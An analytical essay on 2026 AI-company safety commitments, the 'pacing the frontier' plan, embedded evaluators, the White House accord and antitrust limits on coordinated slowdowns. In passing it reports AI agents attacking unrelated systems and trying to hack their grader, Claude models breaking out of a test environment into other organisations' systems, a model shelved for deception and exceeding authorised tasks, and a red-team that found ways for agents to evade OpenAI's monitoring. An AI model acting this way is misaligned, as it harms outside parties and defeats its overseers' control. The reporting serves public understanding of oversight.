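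OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for the exception for rivals. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the last condition. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and its own contribution to the risk looks smaller when the rival's system is more dangerous.

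On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development even if other developers continued. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

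The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on competitors, which deals mainly with "highly capable" models. For now, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
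- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Anthropic doesn't promise to wait if a close rival has weak safeguards or if it can't tell how good the rival's safeguards are, which is when people worry most about racing. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces, provided this costs Anthropic no more than it cost the rival, though the effort need not include delaying a model. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July.

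Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for later models might be impossible without collective action. RAND, a research organisation, considered security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would go against the spirit of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors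 are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Many outsiders considered it a broken promise, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had never described their commitment as depending on what other companies did. This is mostly fair, although since 2024 the policy had included an exception for cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic gave up the general promise in 2026, before it had encountered such a rival.

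The repeated game partly supports Anthropic's position, because restraint lasts in that game only if each company holds back on the condition that the others do too. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Together, the clauses also mean that one careless developer near the front of the race could release Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from some of their strictest promises.

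### How well the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protects its models well but says nothing about it also scores zero, so these low scores may partly reflect secrecy. Secrecy is itself a problem, because rivals and the public cannot rely on safeguards they know nothing about.

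Twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. These grades measure the quality of the written policies, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies did.

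In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or only allows. They found that it leaves OpenAI's chief executive free to deploy very dangerous systems. A company can therefore fully comply with its framework and still release a model that most readers of the framework would expect it to withhold.

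Some of the clearest failures concern promises with a number or a date. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better chips for profitable work. It dissolved the team in 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document for the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

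Anthropic also loosened a requirement just before it would have applied. In May 2025, the company decided that security at its third level of safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, and later that month it used this level for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. This is plausible, but a company under pressure to release a model should not be the only one to judge whether it is right.

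Other promises did change companies' behavior. To meet its third level, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and later said their cost had been reasonable. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He met no resistance from the company. The public does not know how long the delays were or what prompted them. The delays suggest that a committee with the power to halt a release can slow one company's products, but not that the companies together reached any level of ability later than they otherwise would have.

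### Do promises become laws?

Anthropic considers its policy a partial success because other companies and then governments copied it. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Voluntary promises probably made these laws easier to pass, because once several large companies had written frameworks, others could hardly claim it was impossible. Carmakers similarly found it harder to call exhaust controls impossible after outside suppliers had built them.

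Legislators most readily copied the part of Anthropic's policy that required a company to publish how it manages its risks. Publishing such a framework is much less of a burden for a company than stopping development. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own before any model had seriously tested it.

Legal penalties may even encourage companies to promise less. If a government can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to leave out commitments it might later regret. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that this framework left out the commitment to stop development at Critical ability. The commitment remained in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which was still in effect but which OpenAI had not written to comply with those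 rules.

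## The 2026 plan to pace frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for a way to slow the whole industry at once, something no company could promise by itself. Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September, and leaders of three rival companies endorsed it within hours. Several companies have since become more cautious in some ways, but they have not announced any agreement to slow down together.

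### What the employees asked for

Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

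The signatories asked only for the option of slowing down later and promised nothing about their own work in the meantime. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he hoped companies would start designing the tools voluntarily before the government became involved.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the first criticisms, including naivety about China, regulatory capture, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own. The last criticism is fair when aimed at a chief executive like Amodei, but most of the signatories do not decide what their companies train. A company that stops alone may also lose, like the one that earns 0 in the repeated game.

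Schulman also thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which may be its most useful effect. In the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm does what it expects its rival to do, so a firm has some reason to change its expectations if it learns that its rival's chief scientist wants to be able to slow down. A signature is only weak evidence of this, though, because signing a statement is easy.

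The employees did not define pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to the statement, defines it as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability. By that standard, pacing has worked only if developers reach that level later than they otherwise would have.

Amodei uses a looser definition. He wants companies to take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and protect them against misuse, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. A company with very fast safety research could meet his definition without slowing down.

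### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control AI.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance.

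The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that much more capable agents could behave the same way in the future. He thinks in six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Other companies have had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes attack systems they should leave alone. Amodei's forecast is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly the agents improve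 compared with everyone's defences.

It is also unclear whether more time would have prevented the incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had some time to act on the warnings and did not use it well.

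### The plan for companies

Amodei's plan would first require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

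Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company could see what Anthropic left out and whether it was already using an unreleased model for research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain.

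The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

Amodei would use the extra time mainly to study alignment in today's models, which are capable of significant deception and cyberattacks, unlike those of 2023. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

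He hopes to gain this time without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. A single company can do that only if its rivals slow down by a similar amount, so most of the benefit he describes depends on the second and third steps.

### What the rivals endorsed

Berkowitz reports that the endorsements arrived within nine hours of the essay. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work.

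None of the three named a speed, a date, a level of ability or a model that his company would hold back. Altman was the most specific. ABC News reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would admit them too, and added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. He had also just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

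### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted evaluators that autumn. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
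| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Some redactions are reasonable, because a report that explained how to get past a company's security would help attackers. But delays and redactions matter more if the evaluators have to verify an agreement between rivals. They would then need a way to report a breach of the agreement quickly, even if the details came later.

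Deep access can reveal problems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

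### The accord at the White House

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

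- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though it left open making the measures law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

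For two months the accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December, each must set up the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

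Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to those in his plan. It does support his first step, although an outside auditor can do much less than an evaluator with employee-like access. The regular meetings could eventually help with the second. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply with the whole accord and still speed up.

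### Models that waited

The day before the accord, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

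Shelving the model was a real sacrifice, and no law or agreement required OpenAI to make it. But the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, at most about seven weeks after the shelved one could first have come out. A company can also still use what it learned while building a model it shelves. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which does not necessarily mean they were slowing its research.

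*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, putting off pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

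He called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true for Anthropic, since the delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival.

The delay may have far less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it pushes back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay, so they can start the training run with better methods than they would have had six weeks earlier.

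Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates for each measure are:

| Measure | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
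|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model and slows the research that would produce the next one. It directly targets recursive self-improvement, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland says, and they assume that the company follows the rule even when it starts to harm its business. The effect also depends heavily on who decides whether a model advances the frontier. A company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements and counting none as an advance, which is why Lifland's calculation for the longer wait includes every improvement.

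### Did AI slow down?

Public models showed no sign of a slowdown. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 174 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate, and the new record was above the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

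The same months look quite different depending on which announcements one reads:

| 2026 | Signs of caution | Signs of speed |
|---|---|---|
| September | Three rivals endorse pacing; OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign the accord | OpenAI unveils a large set of products for more independent AI |
| October | METR's staff start work inside Anthropic | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis |
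| November | OpenAI admits four evaluators; Anthropic discloses its delay and waiting period | Claude Fable 5.2 sets a record and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties it |

The November records do not prove that the plan had failed. Companies had probably done much of the work on those models before Amodei published his essay, and his six-week delay affects a model that nobody outside Anthropic has seen. A delay in pretraining also does not stop a company from improving a model it has already pretrained. The first public evidence of the delay might be a longer gap before Anthropic's next major model, but outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic to tell them when it would otherwise have released the model.

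The index is also a poor guide to the kind of pacing Amodei describes. It measures how capable models are, not how carefully a company trained them, so a company that doubled its safety research without slowing down would score the same as one that had done nothing. A better test would be whether evaluators saw a company postpone training or internal use because its safety work was behind.

But the records do show that more than two months after the companies' leaders agreed on the need to slow down, the public frontier was advancing at least as fast as before. The public had no way to tell whether private models were advancing more slowly.

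### Can the companies police themselves?

Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that the plan amounts to trusting the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they fear enormous fines.

Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the relationship would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also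 quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

The evaluators have done better so far than this comparison suggests. METR published an embarrassing report about OpenAI, and OpenAI changed its practice. Anthropic also gave up its right to veto METR's reports, which makes it harder to hide bad news without people noticing. But Karpf is right that the companies hold the power, because an evaluator can report a dangerous training run but only the company can decide to stop it. A report that threatens a major release will be a harder test.

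Karpf's description of Amodei's position is less fair. Amodei called on governments in September to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers, and in November he proposed a law requiring them, along with testing and risk assessments. Karpf would answer that Amodei wants the government to impose practices Anthropic already follows, which would give the company an advantage over its rivals. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the practices voluntary. The American nuclear industry's scheme probably worked as well as it did because a federal regulator backed it.

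Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce regulations much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. This would not require anyone to trust the companies, but it would mostly punish harm after it happened, which would be too late in a catastrophe. The threat of a fine might still make companies more careful.

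### The president, the dare and the stock market

Amodei's second step needs a government that is willing to help, and Trump has pushed back against new safety rules. On the day he signed the accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI. According to Basu, Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

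David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. By the end of November they had partly done so. OpenAI had shelved a model and Anthropic had delayed one, both without an antitrust exemption or a new law. This makes it harder to argue that their talk of pacing was only a bid for regulatory capture.

It also shows how little a company is likely to do alone. Anthropic described six weeks as a large sacrifice, and Lifland estimates that it gained the world a few days. Sacks's dare assumes that a company that truly feared its own technology would slow down whatever its rivals did. In the models of racing, a company does this only when the danger is very high. When the danger is lower, a frightened company would keep racing just as a cynical one would, so its response to the dare would not reveal which it was.

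Sacks seemed satisfied with much less than a slowdown. After the accord, he wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, although they had not promised to slow development.

Pressure from investors is another reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will last. In its leaked prospectus, which Basu describes, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf wrote in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic did sell shares to the public in November. Amodei revealed the training delay less than two weeks later, so going public had not stopped the company from accepting a delay of that size. A longer delay would be harder to explain to shareholders while a rival was taking the company's customers.

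OpenAI put off going public, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors can usually wait longer than the stock market for a return, but they would be unlikely to invest at that valuation if they expected the company to fall behind.

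### Should worried staff leave?

Amodei's strategy relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. He gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

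Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards better safety practices but, by staying near the front, also pushes them to build powerful AI faster. He thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the tension, and says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall some way behind and keep part of its influence. Amodei answers that the leader has more influence, but he doesn't estimate how much more, and the case for staying at the front depends on that.

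Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a more drastic conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. Some had already left, including the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. ABC News notes that the industry leaders' agreement on slowing down came after his resignation.

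Staff who stay can argue that someone careful has to be there to notice a deceptive model or object to a release, and OpenAI's shelved model suggests that such people sometimes succeed. If they all left, the companies would probably continue with employees who worried less. But Amodei's account of recruitment implies that leaving can also be effective, since companies that change their practices to attract researchers should also change them to keep researchers. Senior staff who jointly stated their conditions for staying might therefore achieve more than if they resigned one at a time.

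### The case for a full stop

Others want more than pacing. According to Berkowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Lifland also wants a pause.

Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI could bring great benefits such as curing diseases, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The medical benefits are a serious argument against an indefinite stop but a much weaker one against a pause of a year or two, and Amodei himself would like to gain that much time by slower means.

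The main disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control AI that is far more capable than people. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would make a great difference, while Lifland expects it to take many years, even with AI helping with the research. If Lifland is right, a 14-day wait is useful mainly as practice for much longer ones. Researchers inside and outside the companies could narrow this disagreement by saying in advance which results would show that alignment was on schedule. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check whether the companies had achieved those results.

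## Whether antitrust law allows AI companies to agree to slow down

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. In the United States, an AI company may slow down on its own, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all slow down, it risks damages and, in the worst case, criminal prosecution. This is why Amodei wanted the government's support for common limits on the rate of progress. Six days after he published his plan, a group of chatbot subscribers sued four companies, alleging that they had agreed to it.

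### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

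An agreement can be as informal as a nod. But companies that merely copy each other have not agreed to anything, even if each can predict what the others will do. Two petrol stations on the same road may match each other's prices every morning without breaking the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must point to facts that suggest an agreement, beyond parallel behaviour. If they cannot, the judge will dismiss the case, usually before they can demand the companies' internal documents.

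Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the companies cannot defend it by explaining their reasons. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three main steps:

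1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example through higher prices or worse products.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could have offered alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

If the plaintiff fails at the third step, the court may still weigh the harm against the benefit.

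Antitrust law can treat slower innovation as harm. Suppose four AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, and they all agree to spend $8 billion. Each saves $2 billion a year and can keep charging the same prices, because dissatisfied customers can't switch to a company that is improving its models faster. An agreement to slow down for safety could have the same financial effect, so a court has reason to be careful about accepting the companies' claim that safety was their motive.

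### Why danger is a weak defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss their fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper, worse work and leave the public with dangerous structures.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. By passing the Sherman Act, Congress had already decided that competition generally benefits buyers on safety as well as price. Companies that think their industry is an exception have to persuade Congress to change the law.

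The AI companies' argument for pacing is very similar to the engineers' argument. The companies believe competition makes everyone skip precautions, and models of racing suggest that this can be true. Under the 1978 ruling, this argument is not a defence even if it is true.

The ruling still leaves room for some agreements. The court accepted that a profession could help clients choose by having ethical rules against deceptive bids. Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI model is, and a shared safety test would let them compare models and reward careful companies. AI companies can therefore defend an agreement that helps customers choose between competitors, but they will have much more trouble defending one whose whole benefit comes from competing less.

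### From shared warnings to a speed limit

Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. One such threat is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. American companies could share the network addresses and typical behaviour of such accounts. A court would apply the rule of reason and probably find little harm to competition. The companies would run a greater risk if they also exchanged prices or release dates, or jointly decided which customers to refuse.

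Company lawyers are nervous even about this. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them.

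A common safety standard carries somewhat more antitrust risk. Suppose the frontier developers agree to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to publish the results before release. Customers and governments could compare the models, and each company could still do more than the standard requires. A court would probably apply the rule of reason here too.

The main antitrust risk is a standard that keeps rivals out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who narrowly voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability just because they had worked through a respected standards body. A testing rule that cost $50 million to satisfy would be a minor expense for Google but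 could ruin a start-up. AI companies would face less antitrust risk if outside experts and smaller firms helped to write the standard.

A joint rule to pause is harder to defend. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a rule in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
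3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step creates most of the legal risk. Suppose a Google model fails the test because it gives expert help with a dangerous virus. Google can stop its own work without asking anyone. But OpenAI would also have to stop, even if its model had passed, so its customers would wait for a product that nobody had found dangerous. The companies could argue that a rival model of similar ability probably has the same problem, and that the pause covers only related work. A plaintiff would answer that Google could have told OpenAI about the failure and let OpenAI decide for itself. That agreement would be less restrictive, but it would leave OpenAI free to race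 ahead, which the scheme is supposed to prevent.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk differs between them:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Substantial |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Substantial, though an independent auditor makes abuse less likely |
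| Legal requirement | The law | Very low, because the companies are obeying the government |

Only the versions with substantial antitrust risk let companies bind each other without a new law. Alaga and Schuett liked the scheme but singled out antitrust law as an obstacle developers would have to overcome.

An agreed cap on the rate of progress is the riskiest of the four examples. Suppose the leading developers promise that nobody's best model will gain more than seven points a year on Epoch's index, half the recent rate. This would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones and directly limit the quality of the companies' products. Just Security warns that even a joint decision to give new models only to trusted partners at first could resemble a limit on output and might be illegal per se. A judge might still choose the rule of reason, because courts have little experience with agreements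 like this one. The companies would then have to justify the cap, and the ruling against the engineers would exclude their best argument.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic* could test some of this. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the case in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. They want triple damages, which the law allows in private antitrust cases, and a court order to end the alleged agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

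The plaintiffs allege that these companies made their deal largely in public. They cite Amodei's call for "industry-wide coordination" and the endorsements from Musk, Altman and Hassabis. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had been meeting regularly since July. They say OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed on 15 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already been working together for several weeks.

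*Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs support a company's independent decision to slow down for safety. They also accept that the companies may lobby for regulation and ask for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could kill everyone, and thinks it will if the companies control safety through private agreements.

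Public endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement. When Musk wrote that Amodei was right, he agreed with an opinion but didn't promise to act on it. Altman's one specific commitment was to admit embedded evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. Nobody named a speed or a model to hold back, so it is hard to say what the companies agreed to.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is more helpful to the plaintiffs. A cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all their names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors largely did so. Nobody could show that they had talked to each other, but the court found an illegal conspiracy because each had known that the plan depended on the others. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to a plan that works only if rivals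 join.

Airline passengers tried a similar argument more recently. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive said on a public call with analysts that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held back because Delta did not. Both airlines announced the fee within weeks. The judge allowed the passengers' case to go ahead in 2010, but ruled for the airlines in 2017 because the evidence did not exclude the possibility that each had decided alone. The AI plaintiffs could likewise get past the first stage and lose later, unless documents from the private meetings show a real commitment.

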